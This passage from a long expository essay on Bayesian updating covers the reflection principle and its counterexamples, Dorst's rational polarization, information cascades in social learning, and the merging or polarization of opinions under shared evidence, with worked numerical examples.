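The theorem is also useful when everyone shares a prior, since private information can give people different beliefs later. Kartik and colleagues consider sellers who each have private information about quality and can pay for a public test. Before the result, buyers know only that a seller chose to take the test, so they judge all such sellers alike. The least confident of these sellers thinks worse of its product than buyers do, so it expects the test to lower their opinion toward its own. A more informative test would lower it further, so fewer sellers take one. For example, if a company gives its drug a 30 percent chance of working and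 buyers start at 50 percent, the company expects a test with 80 percent accuracy to leave buyers at 43 percent on average, and one with 90 percent accuracy to leave them at 37 percent.

### How people expect others to update

In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested these predictions on about 600 Americans recruited online. They used twelve true-or-false statements, including one that the United States spent more than 10 percent of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. Participants gave the probability that a statement was true, saw a signal that was right either 65 or 90 percent of the time, and then gave a new probability.

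One group did this for all twelve statements. The other two groups did it for six, then predicted how members of the first group had updated on the other six. The second group saw a person's prior, the signal's accuracy and the signal itself, and predicted that person's posterior. The third group saw no signals, only their accuracy and a prior that several people had in common, and predicted those people's average posterior, which is the quantity in the theorem. More accurate predictions gave participants a better chance of a $10 bonus.

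When participants in the third group had nearly the same prior as the people they were judging, they expected almost no average change. The mean difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero with the 65 percent signal and about five percentage points with the 90 percent signal. When the priors differed, participants expected the others' beliefs to move toward their own, as the theorem predicts. On average, they expected the gap to shrink by 12 points with the weaker signal and 17 with the stronger one.

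Those two figures should be much further apart. By the formula for g, the weaker signal should close about 9 percent of the gap for people who start at 60 percent, and the stronger one about 63 percent. Agranov and Detkova found a large difference between the signals only when the priors were more than 40 points apart. For the three politically charged statements, they found essentially no difference.

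They trace most of this weak response to participants' predictions for a given signal. When the correct Bayesian posterior rose by one point, people's own posteriors rose by about 0.6 points, but participants expected other people's to rise by only about 0.4. Participants also seemed to let the other people's prior influence their own estimates of how likely each signal was. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each side keeps its own prior after learning the other's. Outside the theorem, this influence can be sensible because another person's opinion may be evidence.

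Some participants had reported complete certainty, which no signal should change under Bayes' rule. When they received a signal against their view, their median confidence fell from 100 to 80 percent, and others predicted that they would revise substantially. Yet about three-quarters of those who had reported certainty preferred a bet that paid $11 if they were right over a guaranteed $10. For someone who cares only about average winnings, this preference requires at least 91 percent confidence, so many of them were probably very sure but not certain.

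### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm that would forbid people from expecting their own beliefs to shift. His reflection principle requires that

P(A | my later probability for A is r) = r,

for every r that the person thinks possible. Someone who learned only that they would be 80 percent sure of a claim next week should be 80 percent sure of it now. Averaging over the possible values of r, a person's present belief must equal their expected future belief.

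This is a theorem for an agent that is sure to follow Bayes' rule on true evidence. It restates the fact that an agent told only its own private belief would keep that belief. Van Fraassen's principle goes further because it covers every way an agent might change its mind.

His argument for it uses bets. Suppose a doctor gives a drug a 20 percent chance of working. There is an even chance that she will have lunch tomorrow with a salesman who leaves everyone 80 percent confident in whatever he sells. The lunch depends only on his diary, so her becoming confident would be no evidence that the drug works. If she learned today that she would be 80 percent confident tomorrow, she would stay at 20 percent, which violates the principle. A bookie can then offer her three bets:

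1. Today she sells the bookie a ticket for $20 that pays $100 if the drug works. They cancel the sale if she is not 80 percent confident tomorrow.
2. Today she also bets $30, at even odds, that she will be 80 percent confident tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow, if she is 80 percent confident, she buys a ticket like the first one from the bookie for $80.

Each bet is fair by her beliefs when she makes it, but together they always lose $30.

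| Outcome | First ticket | Side bet | Second ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She becomes confident, drug works | −$80 | +$30 | +$20 | −$30 |
| She becomes confident, drug fails | +$20 | +$30 | −$80 | −$30 |
| She does not become confident | $0 | −$30 | $0 | −$30 |

If she becomes confident, she buys back for $80 the ticket she sold for $20, losing $60. The side bet spreads this loss so that she loses the same amount whether or not she becomes confident. In general, let n be her present probability for the claim given that her later belief is r, and let d be the probability of that later belief. Her loss is d × (r − n) times the ticket's payout. If r is below n, the bookie takes the opposite side of each bet.

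### Forgetting, drugs and magicians

The doctor nevertheless seems right to stay at 20 percent. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) collects similar counterexamples from other philosophers. In one, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it has no reason to think they can fly. In another, a person eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget this meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. They will then assign a probability of 0.1 to having had spaghetti that night, but they should not assign that probability while they are eating it.

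In a third example, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. If he goes through the mountains, he forgets nothing and knows where he is on the way. But he also knows that once he arrives, he won't be able to tell whether his memories are real, so his belief that he came through the mountains will fall to 1/2.

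Briggs's solution is Qualified Reflection, which applies only if a person is certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever they become certain of will be true. The spaghetti eater and the traveller fail the first condition. Someone who expects to take LSQ fails the first if the drug raises their confidence directly, and the second if it does so by making them certain of false evidence.

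With these conditions, Briggs derives the principle from the probability axioms and three idealizing assumptions. The assumptions are that people know their own present beliefs exactly, that their possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and that they are certain Bayes' rule is the right way to update.

Few people are certain that they will always reason well, so Briggs adds a formula for everyone else:

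P(A | my later probability for A is r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what their evidence will justify. For the doctor, D is 0.6. It is much smaller in an example about a magician named Persi, who can convince anyone that he knows how a fair coin landed. A listener is 90 percent sure that he does know, and otherwise he is guessing. If Persi says heads, the coin landed heads with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, but the listener will come away certain. Here D is 0.05. Briggs acknowledges that the formula follows from the axioms alone, so it is not a further norm. It shows that people who almost trust their future judgement should almost obey reflection.

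Qualified Reflection still has a consequence that some readers may dislike. Suppose a scientist at a small university thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. Briggs concludes that she should already have doubts if she expects to come to doubt her discovery by responding correctly to true evidence.

Briggs argues that some sets of bets expose incoherent beliefs, while others expose only self-doubt. The doctor's bets with the bookie expose self-doubt, since they show that she correctly expects to reason badly tomorrow. If the salesman cancels lunch, she has made only the first two bets and loses $30. But those two bets would have won her $50 if she had become confident and the drug had failed, so they do not lose in every situation. The third bet removes those winnings only because her change of mind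 leads her to accept it. By contrast, someone who plans to break Bayes' rule and cannot be mistaken about the evidence accepts bets that lose in every situation.

Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* arrives at the same $50 differently. The bookie has to know whether the doctor is 80 percent confident before offering the third bet. If the bookie wrongly thinks she isn't, and the drug fails, the doctor keeps her winnings from the first two bets. Her loss is certain only if the bookie can never misjudge her confidence. Rescorla sees no reason to assume this, since people can misjudge even their own confidence. He also argues that breaking Bayes' rule leads to a sure loss without any such assumption, but leaves open whether that justifies the rule.

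### What the defences of reflection assume

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, accepts that the doctor should keep her present belief. In his view, a set of losing bets shows that she does not regard her later belief as the product of rational learning, but it does not settle what she should change. Anyone who does regard their future beliefs that way must obey reflection, but a person may have good reasons to accept some irrationality. For example, it can be reasonable to forget what one had for dinner if remembering everything would take too much effort.

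Huttegger also gives an argument without bets, based on the expected squared error of a belief. Suppose the doctor becomes 80 percent confident after lunch. By her present probabilities, the expected squared error of that belief is

0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.52.

If she stayed at 20 percent, her expected squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. In general, moving the later belief from r to n lowers the expected error by (r − n)², so only later beliefs that satisfy reflection minimize it. Huttegger extends the result to a wider class of error measures.

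This argument does not require Bayes' rule or a list of possible evidence, so it also covers someone who just plans to think a question over. It does assume that the person can describe their possible future beliefs in advance, and that they could replace a future belief with any other belief that depends only on it. Huttegger counts such a replacement as available if the person has the concepts to express it. By that standard, the doctor could stay at 20 percent even if nobody has ever resisted this salesman.

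Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, defends a principle that requires only that a person's prior be a weighted average of the posteriors they might end up with. The weak version allows some of the weights to be zero, while the strong version requires a positive weight on every possible posterior. Many arguments for Bayes' rule assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true, but this principle also allows for someone becoming certain that it is raining when it is not.

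The doctor's possible beliefs for tomorrow are 0.2 and 0.8. Her belief today satisfies the weak version, with all the weight on 0.2, but not the strong version. If the lunch is certain, her only possible posterior is 0.8, and she violates both. A bookie can then buy a ticket from her for $30 today and sell it back for $70 tomorrow. Her beliefs are also less accurate than if she held 0.5 on both days. Whether or not the drug works, the squared errors of 0.2 today and 0.8 tomorrow add up to 0.68, while those of 0.5 on both days add up to 0.5.

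Pettigrew proves that anyone who violates the weak version faces both problems, provided that there are finitely many propositions and possible posteriors. The bookie offers the same bets whatever the person comes to believe, and so doesn't need to know which posterior the person adopts. The betting argument also supports the strong version, but the accuracy argument does not. Bayes' rule follows from either version if a person will become certain of exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions, with one planned posterior for each. Both arguments show that the prior and the posteriors are flawed in combination, but not that the doctor should change today's belief rather than avoid the lunch.

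### Can people rationally predict their own polarization?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that people can often predict how their own opinions will shift, and that this need not be irrational. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school in 1961. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and those that are true because of facts about the world, while most Harvard students rejected it. Once Cohen had picked Oxford, he could expect to come to accept the distinction, even though his choice was no evidence for it. Dorst thinks the same thing happens in politics, as when an undecided student moves to a liberal city and expects to become more liberal.

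A person can be nearly sure that their belief will rise without violating the martingale property, as with the urn that probably contains only white balls, if a small chance of a large fall balances the likely gain. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst cites a study in which 30.3 percent of students became more liberal at college and 16.8 percent became more conservative. He grants that such figures make a violation hard to prove, and offers a different argument based on how political opinions correlate.

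Nathan is undecided about whether abortion is wrong and whether guns increase safety. He gives each claim a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent, so he also gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that they are both true or both false. He is about to become politically engaged, and knows that most engaged people accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he sees a 40 percent chance of becoming at least 70 percent confident that both are true, and a 40 percent chance of becoming at least 70 percent confident that both are false. In either case he will be at least 70 percent confident that they are both true or both false. The probability he expects to give this in the future is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is higher than the 0.5 he gives it now.

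Nathan could avoid the violation by not treating the claims as independent. If he suspects that one party is right about most things, he should already think it likely that the two claims are both true or both false. Dorst replies with a general argument that allows any initial link between them. It uses their covariance, which is the probability that both are true minus the product of their separate probabilities. The argument assumes that Nathan does not expect this covariance to fall, and that he expects his future opinions on the two claims to be positively correlated. Together these assumptions contradict the martingale property.

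Dorst calls both premises "obviously correct", but the first is doubtful. For any Bayesian, the present covariance equals the expected future covariance plus the covariance between the two future beliefs. If the future beliefs are positively correlated, the expected future covariance must be lower than the present one. Dorst thinks Nathan would then expect to see the claims as increasingly opposed, but Nathan need not. Suppose he is sure that one party is right about both questions and gives each party an even chance of being that party. The covariance is 0.25. If he later becomes 90 percent sure which party is right, the covariance falls to 0.09, but he is still sure that the claims are either both true or both false.

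The covariance can fall even if the claims start out independent. In the earlier example, a patient takes two drugs and recovers if at least one works. Recovery raises the probability that each drug works, and no recovery lowers both probabilities to zero. The two beliefs therefore move together, but after a recovery, learning that one drug works would lower the probability that the other does. Dorst's argument does apply to people who treat political claims as independent and then adopt a party's whole list of opinions. But someone who suspected from the start that one party was right about both claims could come to hold the same opinions without breaking Bayes' rule.

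### Ambiguous evidence

Standard Bayesian models assume that an agent learns the true answer to some question and then conditions on it. Dorst rejects this assumption in his explanation of rational polarization. He argues that evidence is sometimes ambiguous, meaning that a person can reasonably be unsure how they ought to respond to it.

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees a string such as P_A_ET and has seven seconds to judge whether an English word fits it. A fair coin toss decides whether one does. If she finds "planet", she knows that she should be certain. If she finds nothing, there may be no word or she may have missed it. Dorst supposes that a string with a hidden word looks slightly more word-like, and that Haley should respond to this look even though she cannot always tell whether it is there.

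| Situation | Probability | Standard posterior for a word | Dorst's rational posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| She misses a word | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The standard posteriors average 1/2, but Dorst's average 7/12 (about 0.58). Before she starts, Haley can expect that it will be rational for her to become more confident that there is a word. She can also expect to become more accurate, since her expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.083. With a hundred separate puzzles, she can predict that she will become confident that more than half have solutions, although she now thinks it slightly less likely than not that more than half do.

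Dorst proves that, if an update counts as rational when a person should expect it to improve their decisions, rational polarization of this kind is possible only with ambiguous evidence. He suggests that people scrutinize arguments against their views the way Haley searches for words. Finding a flaw is clear evidence that the argument fails, while finding none is ambiguous evidence. If people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their side, each search may improve their accuracy while the whole series pushes them further apart.

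A comment under the blog post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* tries to show that Haley's expectations expose her to a sure loss. With the numbers in the table, a bookie buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if there is a word. The bookie also pays her 42 cents now for a second ticket, to be delivered after the search, that pays $1 if there is no word. She expects to value the second ticket at 42 cents by then. The bookie has then paid 92 cents for a certain dollar. But Haley can refuse the second sale, because by her present beliefs that ticket is worth 50 cents. She loses only if she sets her prices now by the opinions she expects to hold later, and Dorst says she need not defer to those opinions.

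The post's main objection is about what Haley observes. In this model, a string is word-like exactly when there is a word. If she can see that the string is word-like, she should be certain there is a word. If she cannot, her evidence is the same whether she has missed a word or there is none, so her posterior should be 1/3 in both cases. Either way, her beliefs average back to 1/2. The post accepts that people's opinions may drift predictably in practice, because nobody can track every possible piece of evidence, but it treats the drift as a sign of error.

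Dorst would reply that rational belief can depend on features of the evidence that a person cannot reliably detect. Haley must then be unsure either of her own confidence or of her own rationality, because if she knew that she was 2/3 confident and responding rationally, she could infer that there was a word. When there is no word, she should be 1/3 confident that there is one. Yet she thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the rational confidence is 2/3, so her average estimate of the rational confidence is 4/9. Her own confidence is lower than this estimate, although she thinks 1/3 is probably right. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, accepts such mismatches and rejects the requirement that people's opinions match their opinions about what they should think. In the later paper he still calls it incoherent to believe that guns decrease safety while believing that it is irrational to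 think so. His account therefore has to allow small mismatches like Haley's while ruling out complete ones.

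## Do beliefs settle on the truth as signals accumulate?

As a doctor runs more and more trials, her belief approaches some limit with probability one, even though she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average. This follows from the martingale convergence theorem, because her belief is a martingale and, as a probability, always stays between 0 and 1.

The proof counts how often a belief climbs from below some number a to above some higher number b. A belief that never settled would have to do this infinitely often for some a and b. By the p/x bound, a belief below a has a chance of at most a/b of ever climbing above b, so k climbs have a chance of at most (a/b)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. It is enough to check this when a and b are fractions. One can list all such pairs, so their zero chances add up to zero, and the chance that the belief never settles is zero.

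Beliefs need not settle on the truth. Suppose a laboratory deteriorates, so that the nth trial has accuracy 1/2 + 1/3^n. The first trial is right 83 percent of the time, the second 61 percent and the third 54 percent. Every trial is informative, but together they can multiply or divide the odds by at most 9.8. A doctor who starts with a belief of 1/5 that a drug works will end somewhere between 0.025 and 0.71, whatever the results. The averaging property still holds in the limit, so among drugs for which her belief settles at 0.7, 70 percent will work.

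### When the signals stay informative

If every trial is right four times in five, the doctor's log-odds after any number of trials are

−1.39 + 1.39 × (favourable results − unfavourable results).

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. If the drug works, the lead of favourable results therefore grows by about 0.6 per trial, and the log-odds by about 0.83. After 100 trials the log-odds are typically near 82, which puts the probability that the drug is useless below one in 10^35. If the drug is useless, the log-odds fall at the same rate. The prior makes no difference in the long run as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1, because the log-odds then start from a finite value.

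The lecture slides *Consistency of Bayesian Learning* extend this to other signals with a proof that goes back to Doob in 1949. When the state is false, its likelihood ratio averages 1. The average logarithm of a varying quantity is below the logarithm of its average, so if the ratio varies, its logarithm averages less than zero. Each signal then lowers the false state's log-odds by a fixed amount on average, and the log-odds fall to minus infinity as independent signals of the same kind accumulate.

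The argument also needs the agent's likelihoods to be correct. Suppose a fault makes every trial a coin flip, but the doctor still thinks each one is 80 percent accurate. Her log-odds then follow a random walk with no drift, and her belief keeps rising above 0.99 and falling below 0.01 forever. The convergence theorem still holds, because it guarantees convergence only with probability one under her own probabilities, which gave such a sequence no chance. If the faulty trials were favourable 55 percent of the time, she would become certain that the drug works, even if it were useless. In 1966 Robert Berk proved the general result that a Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth ends up believing whichever remaining model best predicts the data, and may oscillate if several predict it equally well.

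### The chance of being badly misled

With correct likelihoods, a useless drug can still have a run of lucky results. Because the likelihood ratio averages 1 when theta = 0, the doctor's odds are themselves a martingale in that case. The stopping argument behind the p/x bound therefore applies to the odds. A belief of 0.95 means odds of 19, and she starts at odds of 1/4, so

P(belief ever reaches 0.95 | theta = 0) ≤ (1/4)/19 = 1/76.

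If the drug is useless, she has at most a 1.3 percent chance of ever becoming 95 percent sure that it works, however many trials she runs. The exact chance here is 1/256, or about 0.4 percent. Being 95 percent sure means odds of 19 to 1, but her odds are always a power of four, so they must reach 64 to 1. That takes four more favourable results than unfavourable ones.

The slides attribute to Lester Dubins a more general inequality that limits the probability of repeated swings in belief. When the drug is useless, the probability that the odds climb from 1/4 to 4 (a belief of 0.2 to 0.8) at least k times is at most (1/16)^k. For three climbs, the limit is 1 in 4,096.

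### Watching what others do

All of this assumes the agent sees the signals. Often people see only what others chose, as when doctors know which drugs their colleagues prescribe but not what those colleagues' trials found. Bikhchandani and colleagues show how learning can then stop after two people.

Suppose the prior is 1/2 and each trial is accurate with probability 4/5. Doctors act in turn, and each prescribes the drug if her belief is above 1/2 and tosses a fair coin if it equals 1/2. The first doctor follows her own result, so everyone can infer it from her choice. If the second doctor's result agrees, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel, so she tosses the coin. The table gives the chance of each pair of choices in each state.

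| First two choices | Drug works | Drug does not work | Public belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prescribe | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6/7 |
| One prescribes | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1/2 |
| Neither prescribes | 0.12 | 0.72 | 1/7 |

The entry 0.72 is 0.8 × 0.9. If the drug works, the second doctor has a 0.8 chance of a favourable result and a 0.1 chance of an unfavourable one followed by a lucky toss, which add up to 0.9.

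After two prescriptions the public odds are 6. If the third doctor has an unfavourable result, she divides them by 4, which leaves 1.5. That is still above 1, so she prescribes anyway. Her choice does not depend on her result, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from it. The fourth doctor faces the same odds and also prescribes whatever her result, as does everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two choices differ, the public belief returns to 1/2, and the third and fourth doctors are in the same position as the first two were. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten doctors is about one in 10,000.

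The public belief therefore stops at 6/7 or 1/7, with equal probability because it must average 1/2. A belief of 6/7 reached by Bayes' rule is right six times in seven, so one herd in seven is wrong, even though the doctors' combined results would eventually reveal the truth. Watching others raises a late doctor's accuracy only from 80 percent to 86 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that, in this model, seeing only actions always brings less than half the improvement that seeing all the signals would.

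With the running example's prior of 1/5, the outcome is worse. A favourable result raises the first doctor's belief only to 1/2, so she prescribes with probability 0.16. If she doesn't, the public belief falls to 1/7 and no later doctor prescribes the drug. The public belief ends at 6/7 with probability 0.08 and at 1/7 with probability 0.92, which averages to the prior of 0.2. About two-thirds of working drugs are rejected.

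The one-in-seven figure assumes that a torn doctor tosses a coin. If she always followed her own result instead, two matching choices would reveal two matching results, and only one herd in 17 would be wrong. She would neither lose nor gain by doing this. Extra public information can also do harm by making choices reveal less about private results. If a journal published one trial with an accuracy of 81 percent before anyone acted, every doctor would follow it over her own slightly weaker result, and herds would be right 81 percent of the time instead of 86.

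Cascades are also easy to break. After a thousand prescriptions, the public belief is still only 6/7. One unfavourable public trial of ordinary accuracy would lower it to 3/5, and the next doctor who got her own unfavourable result would stop prescribing. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following their elders.

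### Bounded and unbounded private beliefs

A cascade starts because no single result is strong enough to overturn the public belief. From a flat prior, a result always moves a doctor's private belief to either 1/5 or 4/5. Such private beliefs are bounded, meaning that they stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Private beliefs are unbounded if signals can, however rarely, move an agent arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1. Smith and Sørensen proved that, when everyone has the same preferences and sees all earlier choices, the public belief is sure to approach the truth if private beliefs are unbounded, but not if they are bounded.

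If private beliefs are bounded, the public log-odds cannot go to infinity, because choices stop conveying information once the public log-odds are too large for any private signal to offset. If private beliefs are unbounded, the public belief cannot settle strictly between 0 and 1. If it did, both choices would keep occurring, with different probabilities in the two states, so later agents would in effect see endless signals of nearly constant accuracy. Those signals would drive the public belief to the truth, so it could not have settled elsewhere.

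Learning can fail without a true cascade. In an example from the Ohio State notes on Smith and Sørensen, signals vary continuously and private beliefs range from 2/5 to 2/3. As one doctor after another prescribes the drug, the public belief climbs from 1/2 to 0.571, then to 0.593, and approaches 3/5 without reaching it. Every doctor still has some chance of breaking the herd, but that chance shrinks so fast that the herd may last forever. If doctors instead keep refusing the drug, the public belief falls towards 1/3, which happens with a quarter of drugs that work.

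Take the unbounded signal σ from the first section, with density 2σ if the drug works and 2(1 − σ) if it does not. Starting from a flat prior, the public belief after n prescriptions in a row is (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). This is 3/4 after one prescription, 5/6 after two and 201/202 after a hundred. If the 101st doctor refuses, the public belief drops to just under 1/3. She would refuse only if her private belief were below 1/202, so her colleagues know that her evidence against the drug was very strong.

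### Certain but slow

Even in this favourable case, society can be wrong for a long time. If the drug is useless, the chance that the first N doctors all prescribe it is about 1/(πN) for these signals, or one in 314 for the first hundred. The expected number of wrong choices is at least the sum of these chances over all N, which is infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. The actual number of wrong choices is still certain to be finite. If doctors could see each other's results, the expected number would be finite too.

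*On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) examines whether a planner could fix this. An exponent α measures how common very strong signals are: the chance of a private belief below a small q is roughly proportional to q^α. The expected number of mistakes is finite if α is below 1 and infinite otherwise. The σ example has α = 1. The planner sees all past choices, decides what to tell each agent about them, and can subsidize either choice.

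Telling agents more helps them choose better but makes them rely less on their own signals, so later agents learn less from their choices. A subsidy for the unpopular choice restores some of that reliance, but it has to grow as the public belief becomes more extreme. Brandl and colleagues prove that when α is at least 1, no combination of disclosure and subsidies with a finite budget makes the expected number of mistakes finite. The budget counts all subsidies offered, including those nobody collects. The planner can keep actual spending as low as desired, because few agents make the unpopular choice and collect the subsidy.

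Hiding earlier choices from some agents can help when signals are bounded. In the cascade example, the third doctor is right 84.8 percent of the time. If the second doctor had not seen the first one's choice, the third could infer both results and would be right 89.6 percent of the time. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, weigh this gain against the benefit of seeing someone overturn a herd, which reveals a strong signal only to people who know there was a herd. In their model, some signals reveal the truth outright, and an initial group acts without seeing anyone else's choices. As conclusive signals become more common, the best size for that group shrinks, until it is best for everyone to see all earlier choices.

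With more than two states, Smith and Sørensen's condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the best dose may be low, medium or high, and readings follow a bell curve around the correct one. A very high or very low reading can make a doctor nearly certain of an extreme dose, but no reading can make a doctor nearly certain of the medium one. Doctors can still learn that medium is best, because high readings convince some that low is wrong and low readings convince others that high is wrong. The general condition, which *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* calls excludability, is that for any two actions, some signal can convince an agent that the first is better than the second.

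### Evidence that fits both states

Learning can also stall at a belief where what people observe is equally likely in both states. Smith and Sørensen found this among agents with different preferences and called it confounded learning. In an example from the Ohio State notes, 70 percent of drivers are going to Houston and the rest to Dallas, but nobody is sure which of two roads leads to which city. At a certain public belief, the share of drivers on each road would be the same whichever road led to Houston, so drivers can't learn which road to take by watching the traffic.

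Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, find a similar trap when people see how others fared but not what they chose. Suppose patients recover with probability 3/4 under the right treatment and 1/4 under the wrong one, and doctors learn only whether other doctors' patients recovered. At a public belief of 1/2, doctors choose correctly equally often in both states, so the recovery rate is the same in both. Whether the public belief gets stuck there depends on doctors' private information. In one family of signals, learning succeeds from almost every prior if private beliefs stay within about 0.3 to 0.7. With a wider range, the public belief may settle permanently at 1/2 from some priors. Precise private signals hinder learning here because they make other doctors' choices harder to guess. If nobody had private information, everyone would know which treatment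 the others had chosen, and each recovery would be direct evidence about that treatment.

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) shows that the same difficulty arises when messages pass through many people. Suppose each person who relays a report has a 10 percent chance of reversing it. After 20 steps, 50.6 percent of reports are favourable if the drug works and 49.4 percent if it does not. A listener with enough independent sources could detect that difference. But if people reversed unfavourable reports 11 percent of the time and favourable ones 10 percent, about 52 percent would be favourable whether or not the drug works. A listener who is even slightly unsure of the two error rates therefore cannot tell whether a small majority of favourable reports comes from a working drug or from a small bias in relaying. Jackson and colleagues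 prove that as the chains lengthen, such a listener's belief stays near the prior, however many sources there are. Someone close to the sources may still learn the truth, so two Bayesians with a common prior can disagree indefinitely.

### Different priors, shared evidence

Suppose instead that two agents start with different priors and see the same evidence. Suppose also that the first agent's prior over endless sequences of observations is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's, which means that the second agent rules out nothing the first thinks possible. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the first agent can then be certain that the second's predictions will come to match its own, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the sequence shrinks to zero.

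To see why the condition matters, suppose the drug works and two doctors watch the same trials. The open-minded doctor starts with a 1/5 probability that it works, and the dismissive doctor starts at zero. The open-minded doctor's belief approaches 1, and she comes to expect 80 percent of future results to be favourable. The dismissive doctor's belief stays at zero, so he still expects 20 percent.

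The condition runs in only one direction, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* stresses. The dismissive doctor rules out everything that the open-minded doctor rules out, so he is certain that the trials will bring her round to his view. She is not certain that they will agree, because she gives positive probability to a long run of mostly favourable results that he has ruled out.

*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) proves the theorem with bets. Suppose the dismissive doctor bets against a colleague who is certain that the drug works. He pays her $1.67 after each favourable result, and she pays him $1.67 after each unfavourable one. Each expects to win a dollar per trial. Each is also certain of averaging a dollar per trial over endless trials, which the other considers impossible. If two agents keep disagreeing,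 they can construct such a series of bets, so their disagreement must come from a difference over what is possible.

Agreement can be slow even when the theorem applies. QuantEcon simulates two people who watch 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. Their beta priors have means of 0.11 and 0.89. By the end, their predictions for the next toss differ by about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event in the long-run future still differ by 0.23.

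### Consensus or polarization

Cases like the open-minded doctor's fall between full absolute continuity and complete disagreement about what is possible. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart prove a result for these cases that they call the Bayesian consensus-or-polarization law. Agent A's prior always splits into a part with weight δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to agent B's prior, and a part that lies entirely on events B considers impossible. If the evidence eventually settles every question, and B can update on anything A might see, then A gives probability δ to complete agreement in the limit and 1 − δ to maximal disagreement.

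For the open-minded doctor, δ is 4/5. If the drug is useless, she will come to agree with the dismissive doctor. If it works, her belief that it works will converge to 1, while the dismissive doctor's stays at 0. She assigns probability zero to the gap between their beliefs settling at 0.6 or changing forever. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the case δ = 1.

Nielsen and Stewart conclude that shared evidence guarantees agreement only among people who already agree on a lot. They deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, since with enough possibilities no single prior can give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some other prior. Miller and Sanchirico add that a prior can seem neutral and still be extreme. An example is the fair-coin model that kept Lindley's scientist from learning, which gives every sequence of heads and tails of the same length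 an equal chance.

However, people who disagree maximally can still make nearly the same predictions. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, another has a uniform prior over its bias, and the coin is fair. As they see more tosses, their predictions for the next thousand will become nearly identical. Yet the first is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 1/2, and the second gives this probability zero, so by the law they polarize. No finite number of tosses could show which of them is right.

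Shared evidence can also divide people who agree. In another example from Nielsen and Stewart, adapted here, one doctor gives a drug a 10 percent chance of working and another gives it 90 percent. Before a fair coin is tossed, both give a 50 percent probability to the claim that "the coin lands heads and the drug works, or it lands tails and the drug doesn't". If they see heads, their probabilities for this claim become 10 and 90 percent. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), earlier research suggests that Bayesians polarize on one question only if they are also uncertain about another, as these doctors are about the drug.

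Such a second question can keep beliefs permanently apart even when the Blackwell–Dubins condition holds. Suppose two doctors both give a drug a 1/5 chance of working, but suspect that the laboratory may have swapped its labels, so that "favourable" means "unfavourable". The first is 90 percent sure that the labels are right, and the second only 30 percent sure. After thousands of shared results, 80 percent of them favourable, either the drug works and the labels are right, or it is useless and they are swapped. The first doctor's probability that the drug works settles at 0.69, and the second's at 0.10. They agree about every future result, as the theorem guarantees, but further results from this laboratory will not bring them closer on whether the drug works.

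## Do people, markets and language models update this way?

The doctors in the running example follow Bayes' rule by assumption. Checking whether a real person does is harder, because an outsider rarely knows what evidence the person saw or how strong it was. If a forecaster raises the chance that a government will fall from 35 to 54 percent after a scandal, nobody can say what the right figure was. But we can use the martingale property to test a long record of such forecasts without knowing the right figure for any of them.

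### Tests that need no right answer

Given everything a Bayesian knows now, the next change in belief averages zero. No fact known beforehand should therefore predict the average change. Let Z be any such fact, expressed as a number. Then

E[Z × (q′ − q)] = 0,

because Z is already fixed when the next signal arrives. To run a test, one collects many changes of belief, multiplies each by its Z, and checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain.

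The simplest choice is Z = 1, which tests whether beliefs drift up or down overall. An autocorrelation test sets Z to the previous change, so it can catch people who overshoot and then correct themselves. A regression test sets Z to the current belief and fits a straight line to the next change as a function of that belief. The slope should be zero.

Augenblick and Rabin use Z = 1 − 2q. By their identity for squared movement, the average then equals the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty. They call this difference excess movement. It is positive if beliefs tend to return toward 1/2 and negative if they tend to move away from it.

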